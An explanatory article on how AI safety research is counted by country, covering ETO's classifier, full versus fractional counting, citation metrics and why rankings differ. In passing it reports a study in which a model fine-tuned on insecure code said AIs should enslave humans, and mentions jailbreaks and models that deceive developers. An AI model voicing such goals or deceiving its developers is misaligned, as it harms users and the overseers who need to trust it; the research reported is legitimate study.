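# Which countries produce AI safety and alignment research

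## What does it mean to say that a country produces AI safety research?

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. Attempts to measure where it comes from nearly always involve counting papers by the countries where their authors work. The latest broad count is by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a public data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers safety papers in English from 2019 to 2024. About 21% of these papers have at least one author at an American organisation, and about 12% at least one at a Chinese organisation. No other country exceeds 5%.

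Narrower counts give different results. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) covers 692 papers, all on bias in AI systems. American authors appear on 389 of them, or 56%. Britain is second with 79, and China and Germany have 60 each. The American share is therefore a fifth on the broad count and more than half on this one, while China drops from a clear second place to a tie for third. Both counts could be correct, because the two teams counted different things in different ways.

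### The kinds of safety research

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working under unusual, noisy or hostile inputs. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), for example, is a benchmark that ranks 11 AI models that drive cars. In simulated snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order, and one model fell from sixth place to last.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Researchers can learn something from inputs and outputs alone, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the mechanistic branch of the field as examining the model's internal computations. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system of AI agents that finds features inside a language model, proposes explanations for them and tests those explanations.

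Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers or users intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none.

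Work on bias and fairness looks for systematic differences in how AI systems treat groups of people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested how 14 language models screen job applicants. A 2023 OpenAI model favoured white applicants by about two percentage points, a 2024 one slightly favoured Black applicants, and a 2026 one showed no gap.

Testing for dangerous capabilities checks whether a model could help someone do serious harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

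These papers have little in common apart from the word "safety". On a broad count, a country with many car makers could rank high while doing hardly any work on alignment, and a country with two or three strong alignment groups could rank low.

### Three choices behind a national share

Somebody has to decide which papers are in the database, which of those are about safety, and which country each one belongs to.

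ETO draws on its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of over 280 million scholarly articles from five sources. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, "articles" include peer-reviewed publications, working papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The safety count uses only articles with an English title or abstract, so it misses work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese. ETO also says it has lost access to many journals based in China. The true Chinese figure is therefore higher by an unknown amount.

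The second choice, what counts as safety, is a matter of judgement. ETO acknowledges that no authoritative definition exists and calls its own "broad by design". Its definition includes robustness, explainability, alignment, bias and the testing of deployed systems, but leaves out most research on privacy. A classifier trained on examples labelled by people applies the definition to the corpus. Other sources define safety differently, and their scope can change. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), deals only with risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the first edition, a year earlier, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts.

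This choice can matter a great deal even within one small field. In the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected, China's share of authorship is 19.1% for work on language models and 1.5% for general work on fairness. China could therefore look like a major producer or a negligible one, depending on which topic a count favours.

Nearly all counts use the affiliation country, which is the country of the organisation an author lists on the paper. The author's nationality doesn't matter, although the notes on ETO's own tables use the word "nationality". A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore adds to the American total. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the public dashboard that carries the count, gives the example of a professor from Chicago who moves from the University of Texas to the University of Tokyo. Her Texas papers still count for the United States, and her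 Tokyo papers count for Japan.

The rule has some odd edges:

- For an organisation with an entry in ROR, a public register of research organisations, ETO takes the country from the register. It also tries to merge variants of a name, such as "Google" and "Google UK". A researcher in an American company's London office may therefore count for the United States.
- Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan have their own country codes in the standard list. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, points out that "China" in such data can mean the mainland only.
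- Some researchers hold posts in two countries at once. Who gets the credit then depends, as Hung notes, on how the database has recorded the affiliations, and it may not do so consistently.

### Scoring a paper with authors in several countries

Suppose a paper has three authors in the United States, one in Britain and one in China. Full counting gives one whole paper to every country with at least one author, so each of the three gets one. Fractional counting divides the paper in proportion to each country's authors, so the United States gets three-fifths and Britain and China get one-fifth each. There are other methods, and the table adds two of them.

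| Method | United States | Britain | China | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting, by author | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fractional counting, equal shares per country | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| First author only (here an American) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The OECD's AI Policy Observatory offers fractional counts by author, and its methodological note *OpenAlex* uses a similar example. ETO uses full counting, so its 21% is the share of papers with at least one American author.

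The better method depends partly on what one wants to know. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports the view that full counting measures participation and fractional counting measures contribution, though most of the comparisons it covers favour fractional counting. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, prefer to divide credit by author or by address. Their reason is that if a paper has nine authors at one organisation and one at another, equal shares would give each organisation half the credit, though the first very probably did most of the work. Full counting is more practical when records are incomplete, because one known affiliation is enough to credit a country, while a proper fraction requires all of them.

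Gauffriau and Larsen (2005), in *Counting methods are decisive for rankings based on publication and citation studies*, found that full and fractional counts give widely different results, and concluded that rankings made by different methods are not comparable. The choice of method may also affect the gap between the United States and China. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) found that, for very highly cited papers, switching from full to fractional counting lowers the American figure by more than the Chinese one. If the same is true of safety papers, full counting makes the American lead look somewhat bigger than fractional counting would.

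Real author lists are more complicated than the invented one. The alignment paper by Betley and colleagues has nine authors: three at American organisations, three at British ones, one in Poland, one in Canada and one with no affiliation. Full counting credits each of the four countries with one paper. Fractional counting by author gives the United States and Britain a third of a paper each and Poland and Canada a ninth each, and leaves the last ninth unassigned.

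### Why the shares do not add up to 100%

Full counting credits some papers more than once, so national shares can add up to more than 100%. If a database held only the five-author paper above and another by Americans alone, the United States would appear on 100% of the papers, Britain on 50% and China on 50%, a total of 200%.

Missing records have the opposite effect. If the database also contains six safety papers with no listed affiliations, they count toward the total but not toward any country. The United States then appears on two of eight papers, so its share falls from 100% to 25%, and Britain and China appear on 12.5% each. The shares now sum to 50% instead of 200%, although the authorship of the original two papers hasn't changed.

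ETO's broad count includes papers without affiliations in its overall totals, and the shares of the ten leading countries add up to only about 57%, despite the double counting. Smaller producers must account for part of the rest, and missing records probably account for much of it. In the full Merged Academic Corpus, which covers all subjects, ETO has no author data for 21% of articles and no country for 28% of organisations. The OECD's note *OpenAlex* states that affiliations are available for only about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex, a large open database that is one of the corpus's sources.

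The 21% is therefore best read as the minimum share of papers with an American author. The ratio between two countries is more reliable, because missing records barely change it if they are about equally common for both. ETO has 11,829 American papers and 6,772 Chinese ones, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. In the bias papers of Shrestha and colleagues, the ratio is 6.5 to 1. Missing records may explain some of the gap between 21% and 56%, but they are unlikely to explain why China trails the United States by so much more in the bias papers. That has more to do with the subject, and perhaps with the databases each team searched.

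### Top-cited papers

Many counts also give figures for top-cited papers, which ETO defines as the 10% of papers from each publication year with the most citations. ETO compares papers within the same year because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

A good reason to look at the top tenth instead of the average is that a few papers collect most of the citations. Among the bias papers, Shrestha and colleagues found a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. One famous paper can raise a small country's average for years, but it adds only one to the country's count of top-cited papers.

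Citations are at best a rough guide to quality. Hung treats them only as a measure of influence, since they also depend on the size of a field, its citation habits and how visible its authors are. Papers with authors in several countries also tend to be cited more, according to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*. Full counting credits each of those countries with the whole paper, so a country whose researchers often work with foreigners has an advantage in counts of top-cited papers. That advantage may have little to do with how much the country contributed.

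### What a count of papers leaves out

The largest gap is probably unpublished company work, since the developers of the most advanced models keep much of their internal testing and research private. ETO warns that commercial and military research may never reach the public, and that it cannot tell how much there is. Databases can also miss research that companies do release. Hung suggests that the American share of AI papers has fallen partly because researchers have moved from universities to companies, whose output is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, counts of safety papers would understate the countries with the leading AI developers, above all the United States. The missing Chinese-language papers cause an error in the other direction, and there is no good estimate of the size of either error.

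Blog and forum posts are also missing from these counts unless someone turns them into papers. This matters more in alignment than in most sciences, because alignment researchers often publish first, and sometimes only, on a company's research blog or on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A count limited to alignment could therefore miss a lot of research, while a broader count misses little because work on robustness and bias mostly goes to conferences and journals.

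Publication counts give every paper the same weight, regardless of quality. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot review of alignment papers that checked for independent verification of results and found none in any paper it coded. A pilot can't settle much about a whole field, and this one gives no breakdown by country, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring that the country that publishes the most knows the most. ETO also advises against using its figures to decide which country is ahead.

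## How are AI safety papers picked out from millions of others?

ETO classifies about 56,000 articles in its Merged Academic Corpus as AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024, a total calculated from the 11,829 American papers and their 21% share. No team could read millions of abstracts, so software selects the papers. It keeps those with an English title or abstract, then those about AI, then those about safety. It misses some relevant papers and includes some irrelevant ones, and these errors may not affect every country equally.

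### Finding the AI papers

The corpus's five sources are The Lens, a commercial database; arXiv, a large open site for preprints; Papers with Code, a free platform for machine learning papers; Semantic Scholar; and OpenAlex. The same paper often appears in several of them, perhaps once as a preprint and again as a conference paper. ETO treats two records as one article if they match on two of four items: title, abstract, references and DOI (a standard identifier for publications). It also merges records that match on one of these items plus the year or the authors' surnames, or that have near-identical text and the same year. The merged article takes the earliest year listed in its records.

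The language filter may lower China's count less than one would expect, because many Chinese papers have an English abstract. For *Identifying AI Research* (2023), Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham searched an older version of the corpus that still included a large Chinese journal database. They used English keywords and a smaller number of Chinese ones. About 96% of the AI papers they found had some English text, and 26% had some Chinese.

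The loss of the Chinese database probably affects China's measured share more than the filter does. China accounted for 38% of AI papers in the older corpus, where the classifier worked only on English text, and now accounts for 25% in the Almanac. The missing journals may explain a good part of this gap, but not all of it, because the years covered and the conditions for inclusion also differ.

ETO finds AI papers using subject tags from arXiv, which authors choose and volunteer editors correct. It trained SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, on the titles and abstracts of the tagged papers, then ran it on all other English-language papers from 2010 onwards. When Schoeberl and colleagues tested the model on arXiv papers held back from training, 89% of the papers it selected were AI papers (its precision), and it selected 87% of the AI papers in the test set (its recall).

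The classifier is less accurate on papers from outside arXiv. It recognised 81% of the papers at 13 leading AI conferences as AI. It missed, for example, a 2014 paper on correcting for selection bias. *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) compared an arXiv-trained classifier with one trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT models. The GPT-trained classifier got 82% of top-conference papers right, nine percentage points more than the arXiv-trained one. These errors also affect the safety count, because a paper that ETO doesn't recognise as AI can't get a safety tag.

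### What ETO means by safety research

Under ETO's definition, a safety paper must be mainly about getting AI systems to do their job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". A paper on a better training method would normally not count, even if the method might make a self-driving car safer, because the link to safety has to be direct.

| Normally counts | Normally doesn't count |
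|---|---|
| Robustness, including hostile or noisy inputs | Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Explainability | Arguments about what fairness or ethics ought to mean |
| Reward specification: giving a system the right goal | Most work on public policy |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Research agendas |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their training data | Studies of AI research, such as surveys and paper counts |
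| Monitoring and control of AI systems | Use of AI against outside problems, such as crime |
| Testing in the setting where people will use the system | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| AI systems that work well with people | Indirect effects of AI on society |

Some of these distinctions are narrow. A paper on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values counts as safety research, but one arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than duty-based ethics does not. Papers on governance measures count if the measures affect how a system performs. Public policy papers usually don't count, because they tend to be about incentives for developers. ETO told its readers to leave out any paper whose subject was unclear.

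The definition also sets no minimum for how serious the harm must be, so a paper on blurry medical images and a paper on models that deceive their developers each count once.

### How ETO built the safety classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre behind ETO, independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels matched 75% of the time.

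That agreement is weaker than it sounds. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the papers in its test set were safety papers. Two people labeling papers at random in that proportion would agree about 57% of the time. If the 256 papers had a similar mix, the readers' agreement was only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

A few thousand examples is not much to train a classifier on, so ETO used a technique called weak supervision, in which rough rules supply most of the labels:

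1. The team wrote 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 look for keywords, text patterns, venues or dates, and 14 depend on which group of similarly worded papers an article falls into.
2. It tested the rules on a development set and kept only those with a precision of at least 74%. On average about five rules applied to each paper, and they contradicted each other on about a tenth of papers.
3. Software combined the rules' answers into one provisional label per paper. The papers included 15,000 AI papers that nobody had labelled by hand.
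4. ETO trained a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model, on the provisional labels.

The finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% against the hand labels in the test set. These scores imply that it agreed with the hand labels on about 85% of papers, more than the second group of human readers did. The 256 papers may have been unusually hard, but the vagueness of "AI safety" seems to be at least as big a problem as the quality of the software.

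The test set was also small. If it held 15% of the hand-labelled papers, as ETO's description suggests, it had about 420 papers, about 130 of them on safety. Chance alone could then put either rate off by about seven percentage points.

### What the errors could do to the count

The two rates allow a rough correction of the total:

selected papers × precision ÷ recall = 56,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 51,000

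On these figures, about 41,000 of the selected papers are safety papers, 15,000 aren't, and the classifier has missed about 10,000 others. If the AI filter also misses 13% of safety papers, the same share as for AI papers on arXiv, the combined recall falls to about 69% and the estimated total rises to 59,000. The total is fairly stable because the wrongly included papers partly offset the missed ones.

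National shares are less stable. Suppose, for illustration, that the 15,000 wrongly included papers are ordinary AI papers and come from the same countries as AI research in general. By the Almanac's count, China produces 25% of all AI papers, the United States 14% and India 10%. About 3,800 of China's 6,772 safety papers would then be mistakes, compared with 2,100 of the 11,829 American ones. Removing all the mistakes would raise the American share from 21% to 24%, and lower China's from 12% to 7% and India's from 4% to 2%. The United States would have more than three times as many safety papers as China, up from 1.7 times.

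This estimate is no better than ETO's, because the classifier presumably makes most of its mistakes on papers that resemble safety research, and those may come from a different mix of countries.

The missed papers could also shift the shares in the opposite direction. ETO has a separate category for adversarial machine learning, which largely covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them. China has 27% of the papers in that category and the United States has 18%. If the 10,000 missed safety papers had the same shares, correcting for both kinds of error would leave the United States at 23% and China at 11%, close to their uncorrected shares.

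The classifier may miss Chinese work of this kind. ETO's safety definition includes adversarial inputs, yet China has 8,984 papers under adversarial machine learning and only 6,772 under safety as a whole, so at least 2,200 of the adversarial papers lack a safety tag. Some of these may not be about safety. ETO appears to assign the adversarial category by a looser method, which compares a paper's text with Wikipedia articles, and the category could include many papers on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images that has little to do with safety.

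### Does the precision hold outside the test set?

ETO took some of its labelled papers from safety conferences and workshops, so safety papers were much more common among them than in the corpus. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety papers at about 2% of AI research for 2018 to 2023, and the newer figures imply about 3% (56,000 out of roughly 1.85 million).

A classifier's precision, the share of the papers it accepts that actually belong, depends on how common relevant papers are. Suppose a classifier finds every relevant paper but also accepts 1% of the irrelevant ones. If a third of all papers are relevant, about 2% of the papers it accepts will be wrong. If only 3% are relevant, about 24% will be wrong.

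In the test set, the classifier wrongly accepted about 13% of the papers that were not about safety. At that rate, it would wrongly accept over 230,000 of the 1.8 million other AI papers in the corpus. ETO selected only 56,000 papers, so the real rate must be far lower. That makes sense if the test set was full of papers that were almost about safety, while most AI papers look nothing like safety research. But nobody has published the real rate, and small differences in it have large effects. The table is still based on the assumption that wrongly accepted papers come from the same countries as AI research in general.

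| Other AI papers wrongly accepted | Wrong papers among the 56,000 | Precision | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 84% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.83% | 15,000 | 73% | 24% | 7% |
| 1% | 18,000 | 68% | 24% | 6% |
| 1.25% | 22,500 | 60% | 26% | 3% |

The bottom row is close to the worst possible case. If more than about 23,000 papers were wrongly counted as safety research, India would have more mistakes than papers counted. So either the precision is above about 58%, or the mistakes don't follow the pattern of AI research in general. A Chinese share of 3% also looks implausible given how much Chinese work there is on adversarial attacks. The second or third row seems a reasonable guess at the worst case for China.

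### Can rules from 2023 recognise current research?

ETO added the safety tag in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Its change log lists later updates to the data sources, affiliations and research fields, but no new safety classifier.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 papers on large language models for 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886% over the period. Safety research on these models has introduced terms such as "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions. Rules from early 2023 may not cover such terms well, and nobody could have tested the date-based rules on papers from 2024.

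Keyword lists can become outdated quickly. An earlier CSET project used 104 English keywords from 2019 and 2020 to identify AI research. They include "Boltzmann machine" but neither "language model" nor "transformer", the design behind today's language models. Schoeberl and colleagues found that this list recognised only half of the papers at top AI conferences. ETO's safety classifier should become outdated more slowly because it was trained on whole titles and abstracts and doesn't depend on exact matches, but it could still miss newer work because it was trained on papers from its time.

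It is unclear which country loses most from this. China has 29% of language-model papers and the United States 15%, so China would lose more if safety work on language models were distributed the same way. But the distribution may well be different, since many of the leading developers are American.

For newer topics, ETO has replaced written rules with a language model. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each paper in a sentence, then judge from the summary whether the paper was about developing language models. Precision was 88% and recall 100%. Language model development is easier to define than safety, so a safety count made this way would probably be less accurate, even with the much stronger models available now, but it would depend less on a single year's vocabulary.

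### Searching for keywords instead

Most researchers don't have a team to build classifiers, so they usually type a query into a database instead. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt to measure the field in *AI safety*, which covered papers from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a separate query for each subfield, such as "adversarial examples" for adversarial robustness, and adjusted each one until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant.

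That procedure controls precision but doesn't measure recall. Their query for value alignment, for example, required the word "ethics", so it would miss a technical paper that never used the word. For some subjects, such as verifying that a system meets its specification, they found no workable query. They also included privacy, which ETO mostly leaves out.

In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, with a single query for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They analysed 608 papers published up to June 2025, about 1% of ETO's count.

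| Method | Papers | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's safety classifier | about 56,000 | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| ETO's adversarial machine learning category | about 33,000 | 18% | 4% | 27% |
| Azmi and colleagues' search for two phrases | 608 | 37% | 19% | 8% |

The short query finds papers by people who call their work "AI safety". Many researchers who test image classifiers against hostile inputs never use the phrase, so the query misses their papers. The phrase seems to be more popular in Britain and the United States than in China, so the results depend on what researchers call their work as well as how much of it they do.

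The set is also small enough for one researcher to skew the counts. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford for first place among institutions, with 25 papers each. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, has 25 papers in the set, about a tenth of the American total.

ETO's classifier is better for a broad count because it can find safety papers that don't contain the phrase, and because ETO has published the classifier's error rates. Azmi and colleagues give no error rates, but anyone with access to Scopus can repeat their search in a minute.

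### What outsiders can recompute

The Merged Academic Corpus is closed because it contains data that ETO licenses from commercial providers, but ETO publishes its tags as the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex. The overlay has a row for every work in OpenAlex, with the work's identifier and, where available, the language of its title and abstract and yes-or-no tags for AI, AI safety, large language models and several other subjects. CSET (2026) posted version 5.17.0 in May 2026 as a free 2.8-gigabyte download.

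The overlay doesn't list authors or countries, but OpenAlex does. Anyone who joins the two can recompute the national shares with fractional counting, or look at only the safety papers on language models. The results won't match the Almanac exactly, because they leave out papers found only in the corpus's other sources and because ETO works out affiliations with its own software.

The overlay also lets someone check the safety tag's precision in practice. Reading 400 random papers with the tag would be enough to estimate it to within four or five percentage points and to see which countries the mistakes come from. Recall is harder to check. If about 10,000 safety papers are among the 1.8 million AI papers without the tag, a random sample of 1,000 would contain five or six of them. It would be more promising to search papers that have the language-model tag but not the safety tag, where outdated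 rules would cause the most safety papers to be missed.

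## Which countries publish the most AI safety research?

The United States publishes the most on nearly every count, and China usually comes second. ETO's Research Almanac gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Safety papers | Share of all safety papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 |
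| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 50.9 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 32.0 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 25.5 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 26.9 |

The order from third to fifth place means little, because only 261 papers separate Germany from India and the classifier mislabels far more than that. Counts for the latest years are also probably a little low, because ETO's sources take time to pick up new papers. This affects China more than the United States, since more of China's output is recent.

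ETO rounds its shares to whole percentages, so the total of about 56,000 papers could be between about 55,000 and 57,500. The counts for the ten countries add up to 31,796, which includes some papers more than once. At least 23,000 safety papers therefore have no recorded author in any of the ten countries.

Countries outside the table are unlikely to have written all of these papers. None of them has more papers than Japan, so it would take at least 25 of them, each publishing as much as Japan, to fill the gap. Missing affiliations are a likelier explanation for much of the gap.

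### Highly cited papers

Among the most-cited tenth of papers from each year, 1,643 have American authors and 916 have Chinese authors, shares that ETO gives as 30% and 16%. These figures imply about 5,600 top-cited papers in total, a tenth of the 56,000 safety papers, so the ranking compares safety papers only with each other.

The United States leads China by about the same ratio in influential work as in safety research overall, with 1.79 times as many top-cited papers and 1.75 times as many safety papers in total. The American share rises from 21% of all safety papers to 30% of top-cited ones, and China's share rises in nearly the same proportion. Both shares probably rise partly because influential papers have better records; the ten leading countries' shares of top-cited papers add up to about 73%.

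Dividing each country's top-cited papers by all its safety papers gives a rate that doesn't depend on the country's size:

- United States: 1,643 ÷ 11,829 = 13.9%
- China: 916 ÷ 6,772 = 13.5%

The rate for all safety papers is 10% by definition, so both countries are above average. Another 25 top-cited Chinese papers would have closed the gap between the two countries, which is small enough that it could easily be chance. The American advantage is clearer in AI as a whole, at 16.4% to 13.0% by ETO's figures. American safety papers may stand out less because they make up a larger share of the papers they are compared with.

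Yet the average American safety paper has 48.1 citations and the average Chinese one 35.5. Both comparisons can be right, because a paper that barely makes the top tenth adds as much to the rate as one with thousands of citations, but far less to the average. Splitting each country's papers into those in the top tenth and the rest shows where the difference arises. The averages for the rest are calculated from ETO's published figures.

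| Average citations | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top-cited papers | 235.3 | 171.8 |
| Other papers | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| All safety papers | 48.1 | 35.5 |

The top-cited papers account for about three-quarters of the 12.6-citation gap. For example, Tsinghua University in Beijing has more top-cited papers than Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh (145 to 126), but Tsinghua's average 163 citations each, compared with 366 for Carnegie Mellon's.

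The age of papers also affects average citation counts. China's output has grown faster, so its papers are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. Suppose that in two countries, papers from 2019 average 100 citations and papers from 2024 average 10. If the first country has equal numbers from each year and four-fifths of the second country's papers are from 2024, their overall averages are 55 and 28. Their top-cited rates could still be identical, because ETO compares papers only with others from the same year.

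The published averages don't show how much of the gap is due to the papers' age and how much to a few famous American papers. The top-cited rate is a fairer way to compare the two countries. It gives little sign that Chinese safety papers are less influential than American ones, though some of the Chinese papers' citations may come from other Chinese researchers.

### Is China less present in safety than in AI as a whole?

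China publishes far more AI papers than the United States but far fewer safety papers. A specialisation ratio puts a number on this:

specialisation ratio = share of all safety papers ÷ share of all AI papers

A ratio above 1 means a country has a larger share of AI safety research than of AI research overall. Both shares come from the same edition of ETO's data and cover 2019 to 2024.

| | United States | China |
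|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| All AI papers | 261,681 | 459,932 |
| Share of all safety papers | 21% | 12% |
| Share of all AI papers | 14% | 25% |
| Specialisation ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Specialisation ratio, top-cited papers only | 1.2 | 0.5 |

About 4.5% of American AI papers concern safety, compared with 1.5% of Chinese ones and 3% worldwide. To match the worldwide share, China would need more than twice as many safety papers as it has. India's share is also low, at about 0.4 times the worldwide share.

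The two shares have to come from the same edition because the denominator changes a lot between sources. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, put the American share of AI papers at 18%. Dividing the current 21% by that older figure would give a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5. Hung puts China at nearly 36% of AI papers in 2025, which would lower China's ratio to 0.3. But Hung uses fractional counting, and his national shares add up to 100%, so papers without affiliations don't reduce them as they do in ETO's data.

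China's AI total includes some routine applied work, which makes safety research a smaller share of it. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, has 1,834 AI papers in ETO's data, more than Meta, and they average only 10 citations each. But such papers don't seem to be the main reason for China's low ratio, because it stays at 0.5 when the count includes only top-cited papers. The American ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2 because the United States has a larger share of top-cited AI papers than of AI papers in general.

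The missing Chinese journals probably distort the ratio less than they distort the raw counts, because leaving them out lowers both of China's shares. They would bias the ratio only if safety papers were unusually common or rare in those journals. Correcting for the classifier's mistakes would probably lower the ratio. If China's true share of safety papers is between 7% and 11%, its ratio is between about 0.3 and 0.4.

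The definition of safety is a more serious problem for the claim. In the Almanac's separate category for adversarial machine learning, China's ratio is 1.1 and the United States' is 1.3. About 2,200 of the Chinese papers in that category have no safety tag. Counting them as safety papers would raise China's safety ratio only to about 0.6, but a definition that gave more weight to attacks and defences could raise it further.

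China has a smaller presence in safety research as ETO defines it, and the difference is too large for rounding or a few thousand misclassified papers to explain. Chinese researchers don't necessarily neglect every part of the field. ETO found that they focus more than Americans on robotics and especially on computer vision, which may partly explain the difference. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar unevenness within research on bias, where Chinese researchers account for only 4.0% of authorship on health and clinical AI. They suggest that Chinese work leans toward technical topics and generative AI.

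### Why some counts put Britain second

Other counts produce different rankings. The most recent is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI by HAI, an institute at Stanford University. It covers six leading conferences and counts papers on "responsible AI", a category that includes safety, fairness, privacy and explainability. The table shows how many papers China and Britain have for every 100 American ones, because ratios limit the effect of missing author affiliations.

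| Count | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| ETO: AI safety, 2019–2024 | 57 | 21 |
| Azmi and colleagues: "AI safety" or "safe AI", to June 2025 | 22 | 51 |
| Shrestha and colleagues: bias in AI | 15 | 20 |
| Stanford HAI: responsible AI, 2024 | 41 | – |
| Stanford HAI: responsible AI, 2025 | 206 | 26 |

Britain has 20 to 26 papers for every 100 American ones in three of the four counts that give a British figure. China's figure ranges from 15 to 206. Britain's rank therefore depends mostly on China's figure, except in the count by Azmi and colleagues, where Britain's own figure is unusually high.

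In that count, the United States has 227 of the 608 papers, Britain 115, Germany 55 and China 49. The totals for the 20 leading countries add up to 716, more than 608, so Azmi and colleagues must have counted a paper with authors in several countries once for each country, as ETO does. How these papers are counted therefore doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ.

The search for two phrases is a better explanation. It brings in a lot of philosophy and social science, including the kind of ethics and policy work that ETO mostly leaves out. The journal *Philosophical Studies* has 12 papers in the set, more than all but three other publications. If British researchers write a large share of such papers, as seems likely, the search would favour Britain both by including their work and by missing much of China's work on robustness.

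The small size of the set also matters. Britain leads China by only 66 papers in it, while China leads Britain by 4,301 in ETO's data.

Britain ranks second in the bias papers for a different reason. Its researchers more often join papers with a first author in another country, which describes 32 of Britain's 79 papers but only 9 of China's 60. China has more papers with a first author of its own, 51 to Britain's 47, so counting only first authors would put China narrowly second. Shrestha and colleagues also counted individual authors, and China had 241 to Britain's 183.

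### Why others put China level or ahead

Toney-Wails, who also worked on ETO's AI classifier, took a different approach to finding relevant research. Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, looked for "trustworthy AI", a term that covers much of the same ground as safety but also takes in privacy and security. Their method had three steps:

1. They searched AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from an American government framework for managing AI risks, such as "robustness", "privacy" and "fairness". This produced 322,209 papers, or 14% of all AI papers in the corpus.
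2. They looked at where these papers fell in CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters according to which ones cite each other.
3. They kept the clusters in which at least 25% of the papers used one of the terms. There were 18.

The clusters include relevant papers that use none of the terms and leave out many that use a term for something else. Toney and Probasco had earlier found AI papers with "safety" in the title or abstract that were about checking whether people wore bicycle helmets.

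ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* compares the countries that published the roughly 30,000 papers in these clusters over five years. The United States and China published the most. At least one European country (including Britain) is among the top three in 13 of the 18 clusters.

China ranks highly here partly because six of the 18 clusters are about adversarial attacks, a subject where it is strong. Three more cover image privacy, differential privacy (adding noise to data or results so that nobody can identify individuals) and federated learning (training a shared model without pooling everyone's data). ETO's safety count leaves out most work of that kind. Counting top-three places also gives a small cluster the same weight as a large one, so a country with moderate output across many subjects can look as prominent as one with far more papers.

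An older CSET study used a narrower definition. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, it covered more than 15,000 papers in clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which aims to make a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions. American researchers led in that set. Both studies used clusters from the same map, so the narrower definition probably accounts for much of the difference, though the years covered may matter too.

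Stanford HAI's AI Index is the only one of these counts that puts China clearly first. For 2025, it counted 812 papers with Chinese authors and 394 with American ones, followed by Singapore with 112, Britain with 103 and Hong Kong, listed separately from China, with 98. In 2024, the United States had 788 and China 322. The United States still has the most papers in total from 2019 to 2025.

This count covers much less research than ETO's. The six conferences accepted 4,428 responsible-AI papers from 2019 to 2024, about 8% of the number of safety papers ETO counted for those years. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning generally, and two specialise in ethics and fairness. The count includes papers selected by keyword, and privacy is one of its topics. But these differences can't explain why the order reversed between 2024 and 2025, because the count covers the same six conferences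 in both years. The most important difference is that ETO's figures stop at 2024.

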